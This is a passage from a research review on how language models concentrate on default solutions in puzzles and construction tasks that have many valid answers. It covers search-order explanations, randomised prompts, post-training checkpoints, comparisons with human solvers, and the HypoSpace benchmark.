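Different models also tend to have the same default. Any two of the three main models shared one on 63 to 81 per cent of the symbolic puzzles and 66 to 77 per cent of the logic grids. If one model in each pair had chosen at random among the solutions, these figures would have been about 30 per cent for the symbolic puzzles and 39 per cent for the logic grids. The larger gpt-oss-120b shared its default with each of the others on 76 to 82 per cent of the symbolic puzzles and 72 to 95 per cent of the logic grids. Pooling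 answers from two models helped on ModeBench, but it adds little on a puzzle where both return the same solution.

In an early set of runs on the logic grids, the puzzles' published solutions accounted for only 33 per cent of the shared defaults, where random choice would have given 42 per cent. This suggests that memory doesn't explain the agreement, even though the original puzzles are public and each has one published solution, which remains valid after the clues are removed. The presentation of the puzzle seems to matter more. When Hou and Tang renamed the values in the symbolic puzzles, both models in a pair moved to the same new default on 64 to 75 per cent of them, against 22 to 27 per cent by chance. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the facts about each item did this on only 13 to 17 per cent, against 5 to 6 per cent by chance.

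### When the facts leave only one solution

To test whether a model can still produce the solutions it rarely gives, Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution. In the puzzle above, adding "E1 is in V3" leaves only the second solution. They did this for each of the 288 solutions to the symbolic puzzles, with eight requests per solution.

When given a cue, the three main models produced the intended solution in 95 to 100 per cent of requests on average, wherever it came in a ranking based on the names of the items and values. On six-solution puzzles, the last-ranked solution made up only 4 to 10 per cent of ordinary answers. Success with a cue was lower and more variable on the logic grids, between 77 and 100 per cent.

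The added facts also make the puzzle easier. In the example, once the model is told "E1 is in V3", it has no real choice left, although it still has to work out the consequences. Half of the solutions to six-solution puzzles needed two or three added facts, and three facts leave only two of the five items to place. A competent solver should succeed at most puzzles like these. Near-perfect success therefore shows that the model can construct the rare solutions, but it might still never reach some of them unaided. Zhou and Li's Countdown test has the same limitation because they supplied a first step.

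Comparing cues for default solutions with cues for the other solutions is more informative, because the extra facts help in both cases. On the logic grids, success with the other solutions ranged from 2.0 points lower to 0.7 points higher than success with the default, depending on the model. So difficulty doesn't explain why the rare solutions are rare. They also appeared without help in a fair share of ordinary samples, but the 4 to 10 per cent figure is an average, so the last solution may never have appeared on some puzzles.

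A model's preference for one answer can also become stronger without making the other answers harder to elicit. Hou and Tang left an earlier answer in OLMo's conversation and then asked again. The share of that answer rose by 15 percentage points if it was the one OLMo gave at temperature zero, and by 33 points if it was a different sampled answer. OLMo's success rate when given cues for the other solutions changed by less than one point.

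### A search that stops at the first solution

If a model can produce every solution, something other than ability decides which becomes the default. Hou and Tang propose that models answer as if they were following a simple search:

1. Count the values that the facts leave for each item.
2. Start with the item that has the fewest, and continue in that order.
3. Give each item the first free value in the order the prompt lists them.
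4. If an item has no value left, go back and change the previous choice.
5. Report the first complete answer.

Suppose the school from the earlier example rules out the evening for biology, which leaves four timetables. Biology has two possible slots and the other exams have three each, so this search begins with biology and puts it in the morning. Maths then takes the first free slot, the afternoon, and history takes the evening.

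A search that follows the listed order of the exams first puts maths in the morning and history in the afternoon, which leaves no slot for biology. It then backs up, moves history to the evening and puts biology in the afternoon. The two searches produce different valid timetables, so a model's answers can indicate which search they resemble.

Programmers call the rule of starting with the most restricted item "minimum remaining values" and use it because it tends to avoid dead ends. Hou and Tang use it only to predict answers and do not claim that models carry out this search internally. Their puzzles also cannot distinguish this rule from a cruder habit of starting with the item the facts mention most often, because each exclusion removes one value, so that item always has the fewest values left.

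### Predictions on new puzzles

The idea came from the models' answers to the original 72 puzzles, so matching those answers would be weak evidence for it. Hou and Tang therefore made 48 new puzzles, 20 of which had a structure absent from the original set. They wrote four versions of each puzzle, with different labels or a different order of facts, and recorded every prediction before sampling. They tested the idea on the roughly 150 versions where starting with the item that has the fewest values leads to a different solution than going through the items in name order.

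| Model | Outputs that match fewest values first | Outputs that match name order | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 11% | 37 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 48% | 12% | 36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 16% | 26 |

For gpt-oss-120b the difference was 40 points. Name order seems to have no effect of its own, because the name-order solution got about as many answers as expected if the models had spread the rest of their outputs evenly over the other solutions.

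Across all 192 versions, the rule identified the model's default 63 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a random guess. This fell to 32 to 55 per cent on versions designed to separate different ways of breaking ties. A variant of the rule that recounts the remaining values after every step fitted Qwen3-1.7B's answers clearly worse than the simple rule, but for the other two models it was hard to tell which rule fitted better.

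The explanation also implies that the order of the values should matter more than the order of the facts, because a search tries values in sequence but checks every fact wherever it appears. To test this, Hou and Tang replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, which have no natural order, and listed them in one order or its reverse. Reversing the values moved 38 to 42 per cent of outputs towards the solution the search would now reach first, while reversing the order of each item's exclusions moved only 4 to 7 per cent. On the logic grids, reversing the values moved 33 to 41 per cent. This is the most convincing part of the evidence, because reversing the values does not change which solutions are valid, yet the answers moved in the predicted direction.

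Hou and Tang also told the models which order to follow. On the symbolic puzzles, specifying the order of both items and values raised the share of the intended solution by 39 to 72 points. On the logic grids, the share rose by 27 to 54 points after they corrected an instruction that was ambiguous about which house to start with. They call this the most direct test of their account, but a model that obeys instructions would change its answers in the same way whatever it normally does. The result is better evidence that a user can control the answer than of how the default arises.

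The models' written reasoning gives some further support. For 24 responses per model, the researchers found where the model first guessed a value, and sampled new continuations from just before and just after that guess. Continuations from after the guess reached the original response's solution more often, by 11 to 44 percentage points. The guess matched the search's first guess in 18 of 23 responses from OLMo, but in only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B. Schmid's Countdown model, which came to list combinations until one worked, may have had a default for a similar reason.

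Much of the behaviour remains unexplained. Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice to the models' answers on the symbolic puzzles. The search procedures received 72 per cent of the weight for OLMo but only a little over half for the other two models. On the logic grids, a search that goes house by house predicted 72 per cent of the defaults that two models shared, while random guesses predicted 40 per cent. But three rather different searches give the same solution on 41 of the 48 grids, so this result hardly helps to choose between them.

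### Changing the order from one request to the next

If a model usually reports the first solution it reaches, its answers should vary more when the order of the options in the prompt changes between requests. In the timetable puzzle with biology barred from the evening, the fewest-values search always gives the same timetable when the prompt lists the slots in a fixed order. If the order is random each time, the search can give any of the four valid timetables, two with probability 1/6 each and two with 1/3 each. Breadth, the effective number of solutions as a share of all solutions, rises from 25 to 90 per cent, although the search itself makes no random choices.

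Hou and Tang tried two versions of this. In randomised presentation, a program relabels the values and shuffles the facts for each request, then translates the answer back. In random search order, the program leaves the puzzle unchanged and adds a randomly drawn order for the model to follow. They compared both versions with asking the model to choose uniformly at random and with raising the temperature by 0.25.

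| Change | Breadth, symbolic (points) | Validity, symbolic | Breadth, logic grids (points) | Validity, logic grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised presentation | +28 to +39 | Within 3 points | +13 to +26 | −4.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, little change for the others |
| Random search order | +26 to +42 | Up 3.7 for OLMo, little change for the others | +11 to +24 | −1.9 to +1.7 |
| Request for a random choice | −2 to +2 | −1.7 for OLMo | +1 to +5 | About −5 for OLMo |
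| Higher temperature | +2 to +9 | −2.1 for OLMo | Up to +9 | −8.7 for OLMo, −6.7 for gpt-oss-20b |

On six-solution puzzles, randomising the presentation raised Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions from about 2.5 to 4.6, while validity fell only from 98.4 to 97.0 per cent. Asking the model to choose at random had almost no effect, as one would expect if it still works through the same puzzle in the same order. The researchers tried only one wording of this request, so a better one might work. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reflecting a puzzle's board changed the models' answers.

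Raising the temperature by 0.5 cut validity by 87 points for OLMo and 91 for gpt-oss-20b, but did not affect Qwen3-1.7B. Asking the model to list every solution and then pick one raised breadth on the symbolic puzzles by 20 points for OLMo and 23 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. It also lowered OLMo's validity by 20 points.

The search account also predicted the size of the gains from randomised presentation on the symbolic puzzles. For six-solution puzzles, it forecast gains of 34, 45 and 32 points for the three main models, and the observed gains were 36, 45 and 36. On the logic grids, breadth was 12 to 15 points below the forecast, so something besides the order of values and clues keeps the models giving their default solutions there. Adding preferences for the published solution and for an alphabetical one closed less than 4 per cent of that gap.

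Randomised presentation also lengthened responses only slightly, by 2 to 6 per cent on the logic grids, compared with 14 to 72 per cent for a specified search order. However, it requires a program that can shuffle a problem without changing its meaning, which is easy for exclusions and harder for an ordinary request in prose.

These gains are large enough to make results from one fixed prompt harder to interpret, including most of those on ModeBench. A model that follows the same procedure every time has a PCMD of 0 on a fixed prompt, even if it would give many solutions to shuffled versions of the problem. Someone using the fixed prompt still gets only one answer, but the model may still be able to produce others.

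### The default before and after RLVR

To find out when the default arises, Hou and Tang gave the 72 symbolic puzzles to three successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think.

| Checkpoint | Default solution's share | Breadth | Success with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 64.4% | 58.7% | 99.9% |
| After DPO | 70.2% | 53.4% | 99.3% |
| After RLVR | 70.1% | 53.4% | 99.7% |

Uniform sampling would give a default share of about 39 per cent on this mix of puzzles, so the model already had strong defaults after SFT. The share rose by 6 points after DPO (interval 3 to 9), but the DPO checkpoint also has a different default system prompt, which may explain the rise. The system prompt is the same for the DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and the share changed by −0.1 points between them, with an interval that includes zero. The preference for the fewest-values search over name order did not clearly change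 either.

In this series, nearly all of the concentration was there before RLVR began. Someone who tested only the finished model would have found a default share of 70 per cent and might have wrongly attributed it to RLVR. Zhou and Li's measurements on the same series are consistent with this, since the variety of its first calculations in mathematics also stayed roughly stable.

The result does not completely rule out reinforcement learning (RL) as a cause of the narrowing, because the SFT data came from models that had been trained with it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning mostly written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. If RL had narrowed those models' answers, OLMo could have learned the same narrow range by copying them.

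This RLVR run is also a weak test of whether RLVR narrows the answers to the problems it trains on. Its roughly 105,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The developers tried rewarding puzzle solutions that matched a reference answer but did not find this useful. The model therefore probably had little direct practice on puzzles like these, whereas the Countdown and ModeBench experiments trained and tested models on the same kind of problem. RLVR did raise the model's accuracy on the original *ZebraLogic* puzzles from 60.6 to 66.5 per cent. These results are all consistent with RLVR narrowing answers on tasks it rewards directly and having little effect on the variety of answers to other tasks.

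The largest gap is the lack of a pretrained base checkpoint. Without one, it is unclear whether the default share of 64 per cent after SFT is a large rise, no change or a fall. A habit of filling the most restricted item first could just as easily come from worked puzzles in the pretraining text as from the fine-tuning examples.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did test the base checkpoint of this series, but with a different measure. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising news to mathematics and code, and used an embedding model to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning. Relative to the base model, this diversity fell by 62 per cent after SFT and by another 4 points after DPO, then rose by 4 points after RLVR. They attribute most of the fall to fine-tuning on the output of only two teacher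 models.

This fits the view that SFT caused most of the narrowing, but the measure compares texts rather than counting solutions. Two texts can differ even if they explain the same answer, or if both answers are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 57 to 64 per cent of the fall in diversity remained on the mathematics tasks and less than 10 per cent on one of the coding tasks. The rest came from the removal of errors.

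RLVR also reduced diversity in some cases. The Instruct version of the same model learned to answer without long reasoning. Its RL stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, although the average effect across the 15 tasks was about 5 per cent.

Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93 per cent of its diversity on average. This is not strong evidence that RL does little harm, because at least on GSM8K these models had changed too little to show how RL affects diversity when it makes a model much more accurate. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the problems, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the finished Think model. Several of them had trained on tasks other than mathematics.

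## The same puzzles given to people and to models

A model may strongly favour one solution because that solution is easier to find than the others, in which case people should favour it too. Wang and colleagues gave puzzles with three to eight valid solutions to 521 adults in the United States and to three finished models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). People's answers were spread much more evenly over the solutions than the models' answers were. Part of this difference may arise because the study compared many people with one model at a time.

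### Five kinds of puzzle

In the arithmetic puzzles, the solver combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In the maze puzzles, the solver finds a shortest path from start to goal on a small grid. In the rook puzzles, the solver places *n* − 1 rooks on an *n* × *n* board with some forbidden squares, so that no two share a row or column. In Minesweeper, the solver uses the numbers on the board, which count the mines in neighbouring cells, to pick one hidden cell that must be safe (or, in some puzzles, must contain a mine). In Sudoku, the solver picks one empty cell where a given digit can go without repeating in its row, column or box, even if the board can then no longer be completed.

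For the arithmetic puzzles, Wang and colleagues use the looser rule described earlier, which treats subtraction as adding a negative number. Mirror-image rook placements count as separate solutions.

The main comparison uses 100 of the 270 puzzles, twenty of each kind. A group of 104 people attempted all 100 and got 90.5 per cent right. Each model saw the same boards as images and answered each 100 times at low reasoning effort, with the provider's default sampling settings. At least 98 per cent of the models' answers were valid. The other 417 people worked on the remaining 170 puzzles, which test the effect of changes in presentation.

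People and models worked under slightly different conditions. The models' prompt ends by asking for the first correct answer that comes to mind, a request missing from the instructions printed with the puzzles. People could submit up to four answers and learned when one was wrong, while the models had a single attempt. In the experiments on presentation, 11 to 24 per cent of people's correct answers came after a rejected attempt. Some of these people may have found solutions they would not otherwise have given, which could make people's answers look more varied.

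### How evenly the answers spread

The table gives normalised entropy, from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (an even spread).

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mazes | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
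| Mean | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

On a puzzle with only two solutions, the people's mean of 0.82 would correspond to a split of about 74 to 26. The means for Claude and Gemini would correspond to about 90 to 10, and the mean for GPT-5.6 Sol to 95 to 5. Entropy estimated from about 100 answers is slightly too low, but the error is largest when answers are evenly spread, so it cannot explain the people's higher scores.

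GPT-5.6 Sol's normalised entropy of 0.02 on Sudoku means that it almost always chose the same cell on each board. If 99 of 100 answers were one cell and the other was a different cell, the entropy would be 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the number of legal cells. The model must therefore have picked the same cell every time on some of the twenty boards. People spread their answers almost evenly over the same cells, so the puzzle alone does not lead everyone to choose one of them.

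People favour certain solutions in arithmetic and mazes, and the models share some of these preferences. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts which solution a solver picks from a few of its features. With the other features equal, people were 5.6 times as likely to choose an arithmetic solution that can be built from two separate pairs of numbers, as in (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*). The three models were between 2.2 and 4.1 times as likely to do so. In the mazes, people and models all preferred paths with fewer turns. The models' solutions to these puzzles may therefore be narrow partly because some solutions are easier to find. In arithmetic, Gemini's solutions were nearly as varied as people's.

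Wang and colleagues suggest that difficulty may explain the pattern across puzzle types, but this does not fit GPT-5.6 Sol well. Its solutions varied most on arithmetic and mazes, which were respectively the easiest and hardest types for the models, judged by the number of reasoning tokens.

The ranking of the models may not carry over to other tasks either. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on cognitive tasks, found that repeated samples from GPT-5.2 had 72 per cent of the variability between people, while samples from Claude Opus had 10 per cent. On Wang and colleagues' puzzles, however, the GPT model was the least varied.

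### Models resemble each other more than they resemble people

Two solvers can have the same entropy and still prefer different solutions. To compare the preferences themselves, Wang and colleagues use total variation distance. If *p* and *q* are two solvers' shares of each solution among their correct answers, the distance is

$$d_{\text{TV}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c-q_c|.$$

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the solvers have no solution in common. In the earlier example, policy A splits its correct answers 75 to 25 and policy B splits its own 92 to 8. Their distance is 0.17, which means that 17 per cent of A's correct answers would have to change for A to match B.

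| Average distance from | Perfectly even choice | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.54 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Each model's answers are closer to those of the other two models than to people's. Differences in concentration could explain part of this, since two solvers that favour the same cell, one strongly and one weakly, still have a positive distance. Wang and colleagues therefore correlated the logarithms of the shares, a measure unaffected by differences in concentration alone. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.73 between models and 0.45 to 0.53 between models and people. Two models had the same most common solution on 54 to 68 per cent of puzzles, while a model and people had the same one on 43 per cent.

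How often models agree depends on the puzzle. In Sudoku, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude had the same most common solution on 19 of 20 boards. In arithmetic, Claude and Gemini had the same one on only 6 of 20 puzzles, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol shared with people. In the mazes, the models agreed with people about as often as with each other. When people's answers are spread nearly evenly across solutions, as in Sudoku, chance largely determines which is most common, so low agreement there is weak evidence of what people prefer.

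### Changes that leave the solutions the same

Wang and colleagues also changed how the puzzles looked, or what came with them, without changing which answers were valid. The highlighting, reflection, preceding-puzzle and primer experiments each used five Minesweeper and five Sudoku boards, and the number-order experiment used ten arithmetic puzzles. The table shows how many comparisons had a statistically reliable effect after correction for the large number of tests.

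| Change | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold outline around some cells | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Board reflected | 6 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Numbers in reverse order | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Related puzzle beforehand | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Primer puzzle beforehand | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

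The outlines surrounded about half of the valid cells and an equal number of invalid ones. They affected GPT-5.6 Sol more than people, although the counts make the effects look equal. With the outlines, GPT-5.6 Sol picked an outlined cell in practically all its valid answers. Its answers changed in only half of the comparisons, presumably because its usual cell already had an outline in the other half. The outlines closed 94 to 100 per cent of the gap between the models' usual rate of choosing those cells and always choosing them, compared with 44 per cent for people. A model may treat an outline as a hint about which cell to choose, so this does not necessarily mean that its original preference was weak.

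The reflections are more informative, because a mirrored board contains no hint. Wang and colleagues mapped each answer back to the original board and measured how far each cell's share of the answers had moved. The average distance was 0.92 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.80 for Claude, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.21 for people. Much of the figure for people is probably noise, since two groups of 95 people choosing evenly among six cells would differ by about 0.13 by chance.

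On Sudoku, every reflection moved nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to other cells. The model's near-perfect consistency on a fixed board therefore depends on where a cell appears rather than on its logical properties, which a reflection preserves. In Minesweeper, flipping the board top to bottom changed all the model's answers, while flipping it left to right changed about half. A solver that reads rows from the top and reports the first valid cell would behave like this, because a left–right flip makes no difference when the first row with a valid cell has only one. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it resembles Hou and Tang's account of defaults, in which the search stops at the first solution.

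Wang and colleagues describe the models as essentially insensitive to number order, although GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed reliably with it on half of the puzzles. People and models also saw a priming puzzle, whose only solution can be found with a simple rule, before a puzzle where one of several solutions fits the same rule. The priming did not reliably move either group towards that solution.

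Only people seemed to be strongly affected by first seeing a related puzzle, a reflected or rearranged version of the same board. But the measure almost guarantees a low score for a model with a strong default, because it tests whether a solver's answer to the first puzzle helps predict its answer to the second. If a model always gives one answer to the first puzzle and one to the second, knowing the first answer doesn't help predict the second, even if seeing the first puzzle changed the model's choice. A better test would compare the model's answers to the second puzzle with and without the first. Wang and colleagues collected the answers needed for this comparison but do not report it.

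### Reasoning effort and a human persona

The models also solved the main puzzles at medium reasoning effort, and with a prompt telling them to answer as a human participant would. Neither change made the models choose much more like people. The average distance from people changed by less than 0.02 in all twelve comparisons, and only two changes were distinguishable from zero. Claude moved slightly away from people at medium effort, and the human-participant prompt brought GPT-5.6 Sol slightly closer at medium effort.

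Some larger effects cancel out in these averages. More effort made Claude's answers more varied in the mazes but less varied on Sudoku, where its distance from people grew by 0.08. Adding the persona at medium effort made its Sudoku answers more varied again. Overall, entropy tended to fall with either change. Low and medium are neighbouring settings, so comparing them gives little evidence about a model with no reasoning or with a great deal of it. On ModeBench, where d'Aliberti and colleagues turned reasoning off, some models became more varied and others less. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found opposite effects on word puzzles with many valid answers: with reasoning on, five Qwen models listed more words and found more valid ones, while Claude Haiku listed fewer words.

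All hundred samples used the same persona prompt, which described a single unspecified human. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that when GPT-5-mini repeatedly answered simulated surveys under a fixed persona, its answers varied only 12 per cent as much as those of real people whom the persona described equally well. Giving each sample a different persona might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

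### A crowd compared with one solver

Each person in the main study solved each puzzle once, so the entropy of 0.82 describes a group. Suppose 100 people answer a Sudoku puzzle with five legal cells, and 20 choose each cell. Each person may have picked at random, or each may have a habit that would lead to the same cell every time. The group's entropy is 1 in both cases. In general,

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{answer}\mid\text{person}) + I(\text{answer};\text{person}),$$

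where the first term on the right is the average variety within one person and the second is the part that comes from differences between people. Repeated samples from one model at fixed settings contain only the first kind of variety. As *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) argues, sampling a model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people.

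Wang and colleagues treat answers from different people and repeated answers from one model as the same kind of distribution. They acknowledge that they did not model how one person's answers to different puzzles depend on each other, though their results suggest that this matters. Even when two consecutive puzzles were unrelated, people's answers to the first helped predict their answers to the second on all ten pairs tested. The mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other, averaged 0.40 bits. They attribute such dependence to the earlier puzzle's influence, but it would also arise if some people habitually start at the top of the board and others at the bottom.

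If habits are the whole explanation, the mutual information is a lower bound on the differences between people. With five solutions per puzzle, small samples inflate it by roughly 0.1 bits, which leaves about 0.3 bits. An even choice among five solutions has 2.3 bits of entropy, so differences between people would account for at least about an eighth of the group's variety. The true share could be much larger, because two answers reflect only part of a person's habits.

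The related puzzles come closest to giving the same person the same puzzle twice. People chose the counterpart of their previous solution more often than they would if their choices were independent, but the rate was only a quarter of the way from that level to exact repetition. This suggests that individuals vary their solutions somewhat, although a person who always starts at the top would also switch solutions when the board is flipped.

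Research on other tasks does not settle the question. *Perseveration on cognitive strategies* found that most people often switched between two strategies when both worked about equally well. But *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's scores on personality questionnaires hardly changed on retesting, while a single model's scores changed. Questionnaires are meant to measure stable traits, so switching between valid puzzle solutions may be closer to the strategy switching that Wang and colleagues studied.

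In the main data, each of the 104 people solved twenty Sudoku boards, so one could estimate a person's preferred part of the board from ten and try to predict their choices on the other ten. If the predictions were accurate, most of the group's variety would come from fixed habits. The paper's data statement mentions only the models' responses, so outside researchers may not be able to run this check.

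Comparing a model with a group of people is still appropriate for some purposes. If a hundred schools each ask a colleague for a timetable, the timetables will vary partly because the colleagues differ, even if each colleague would produce the same timetable every time. If all the schools ask the same model, that source of variety disappears. But the results do not show that a model is more repetitive than an individual person.

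### No earlier checkpoints

As with the hosted models on ModeBench, the study has no base models or earlier checkpoints, so the gap between people and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure how much variety RLVR removed. A base model might be closer to the crowd, since it learns from text by many authors, or it might equally have a strong preference for the first legal cell in reading order.

The people's answers could serve as a fixed reference for testing this. All five kinds of board can be written as text, so researchers could give them to the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of an open model such as OLMo 3. They could then measure whether each training stage moves the model's answers towards the human distribution or away from it. They would need new human data for the text versions, because people and models may choose differently when they read a board as text.

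## Constructions: hypothesis spaces, graphs and queens on a chessboard

Wang and colleagues' puzzles have at most eight solutions each. Construction tasks ask for an object that meets stated conditions, such as a graph with seven edges and no triangles. Researchers can shrink the solution set by adding a condition, and can usually expand it by using a larger board or graph. A program can list every solution if it can check all the candidates, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. There are 543 ways to draw arrows among four labelled points without creating a loop, about 3.8 million for six points and more than a billion for seven. Le Bronnec and Yokota note that the need for a complete list favours deliberately controlled tasks.

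### Hypotheses that fit the same observations

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, treat scientific hypotheses as constructions. Several hypotheses can explain the same observations, and the benchmark measures how many of them a model finds. It has three kinds of problem:

- In the causal problems, the model learns what happens when someone disturbs one part of a hidden network, and draws arrows that would explain it. If disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes C, the arrows A→B and B→C are enough. Adding A→C fits equally well, so there are two solutions.
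- In the 3D problems, the model sees a grid from above and builds stacks of blocks that would look the same, with no floating blocks.
- In the Boolean problems, the model sees which traits two parents have and whether their offspring has a trait, and writes a logical formula that reproduces the pattern.

The model makes as many proposals as there are solutions. Validity has its usual meaning. Uniqueness is the share of proposals, right or wrong, that differ from all earlier ones. Recovery is the share of the solution set that the model finds, which is the same as solution coverage.

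Suppose a 3D problem has two occupied squares and room for three layers. Each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 solutions, so the model makes nine proposals. It proposes one valid arrangement three times, a second one twice, and two others once each. The last two proposals are wrong and differ from each other. Validity is then 7/9, or 78 per cent, uniqueness is 6/9, or 67 per cent, and recovery is 4/9, or 44 per cent. Because uniqueness includes wrong answers, it is not very informative by itself. On causal problems with five nodes, LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 86 per cent for uniqueness but only 18 per cent for validity and recovery.

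The table gives recovery at the easiest and hardest of three levels. Chen and colleagues class the first five models as reasoning models.

| Model | Causal, easiest / hardest | 3D, easiest / hardest | Boolean, easiest / hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 89% / 37% |
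| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% / 80% | 96% / 85% | 83% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% / 51% | 100% / 49% | 70% / 24% |
| GPT-4o | 61% / 7% | 59% / 14% | 38% / 14% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 24% / 2% | 19% / 6% | 29% / 11% |

Recovery falls as the solution sets grow, but not always because of repetition. On the hardest causal problems, 73 per cent of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, so its low recovery of 7 per cent was mostly due to repetition. On the hardest 3D problems, only 19 per cent of its proposals were valid, and most of those were new.

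The three strongest models scored close to the maximum on the causal and 3D problems, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger problems. All the models' proposals were still valid, but they recovered only 58 to 72 per cent of 160 causal graphs and 65 to 79 per cent of 125 block arrangements.

### Listing and sampling

These recovery figures measure how well a model extends a list without repeating itself, as in chained generation, so they are not comparable with coverage from separate samples. Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent samples, but in their account of the tasks, the model receives its earlier proposals each time. If a model chose evenly and independently among 160 solutions, 160 draws would cover about 63 per cent of them, whereas GPT-5 covered 71 per cent. On the hardest of the original 3D problems, which have 27 solutions, GPT-5 covered 99 per cent, where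 even sampling would give 64, so it must have been avoiding its earlier answers.

The same problem affects their explanation of low recovery, which assumes independent draws. If *K* favourite solutions together have probability α, then *N* draws find on average at most

$$K + N(1-\alpha)$$

different solutions. With ten favourites that take 99 per cent of the probability, 160 draws would find at most 11.6. GPT-5 found about 114. The bound is correct, but it doesn't limit a model that can see what it has already proposed.

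The dependence between proposals may also explain why Gemini's recovery fell by about 10 points when Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals on hard Boolean problems. Extra independent draws cannot remove a solution already found, so the fall is either noise or an effect of the longer list in the prompt.

The reasoning models mostly recovered more than the other two, but *HypoSpace* can't test whether reinforcement learning widens a model's range, because all seven are finished models from six companies. Claude Opus 4 is grouped with the reasoning models but may have done little reasoning, since it used only slightly more tokens per run than GPT-4o and LLaMA, and less than a third as many as any other model in its group. A model that reasons can also compare a new proposal with the list before answering, which would raise recovery without making its separate samples more varied.

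No model recovered a single formula with four or five operators on the hardest Boolean problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple hypotheses, and the models did strongly favour short formulas. But the equivalence rule may overstate how much the models missed. It treats formulas that differ only in order, grouping or simple repetition as the same, but counts *x* and "*x* AND (*x* OR *y*)" as different hypotheses, although they always give the same result. In one problem with a single observation, the solution set has 40 formulas, but only eight different functions of the two inputs fit. Some of the formulas a model missed may therefore be equivalent to shorter ones it had already proposed. Whether these omissions matter depends on whether each formula stands for a different biological mechanism.

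Asking models for formulas of a particular length recovered a few of the missing ones. It raised Grok 4's recovery of complex formulas from zero to 17 per cent in one test, but cut DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery from 26 to 6 per cent.

### Graphs built to order

A Stanford student's coursework compares a model before and after RL on a very small scale. The student asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for graphs that meet conditions such as "six nodes, seven edges, connected, no triangles", and a program checked the answers. The starting model is instruction-tuned, not a pretrained base model.

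One version of the model learned through plain GRPO. Another also earned a bonus for graphs that differed from others in the same group of attempts. For two graphs with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, the difference is

$$1-\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|},$$

which is 0 if all edges match and 1 if the graphs have none in common. The table counts the hard prompts for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct, with the bonus at a weight of 0.3.

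| Model | 15 hard prompts used in training | 8 new hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12 | 6 |
| After GRPO | 10 | 4 |
| After GRPO with the bonus | 14 | 3, 4, 5 and 5 in four runs |

GRPO lost two prompts in each test, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. The bonus seemed to help on the training prompts, but the advantage nearly disappeared on new ones. These figures also measure problem coverage, not solution coverage.

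To measure variety, the student grouped correct graphs by structure, counting graphs that differ only in node numbering as one. For example, a connected graph with four nodes, four edges and no triangles must be a ring. There are three ways to number a ring of four, so this problem has three solutions by edge list but one by structure.

On the easy prompts, the number of different structures divided by the number of correct graphs fell from 55 to 44 per cent after GRPO. The model also produced more correct graphs, about 10.1 out of 16 instead of 6.7. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4.4 different structures per prompt after training, up from 3.7. The ratio tends to fall as accuracy rises, because a model with more correct answers has more chances to repeat one, while distinct@k tends to rise with accuracy. Neither measure shows whether the model's preferences among correct graphs became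 narrower.

### Queens and conflicting targets

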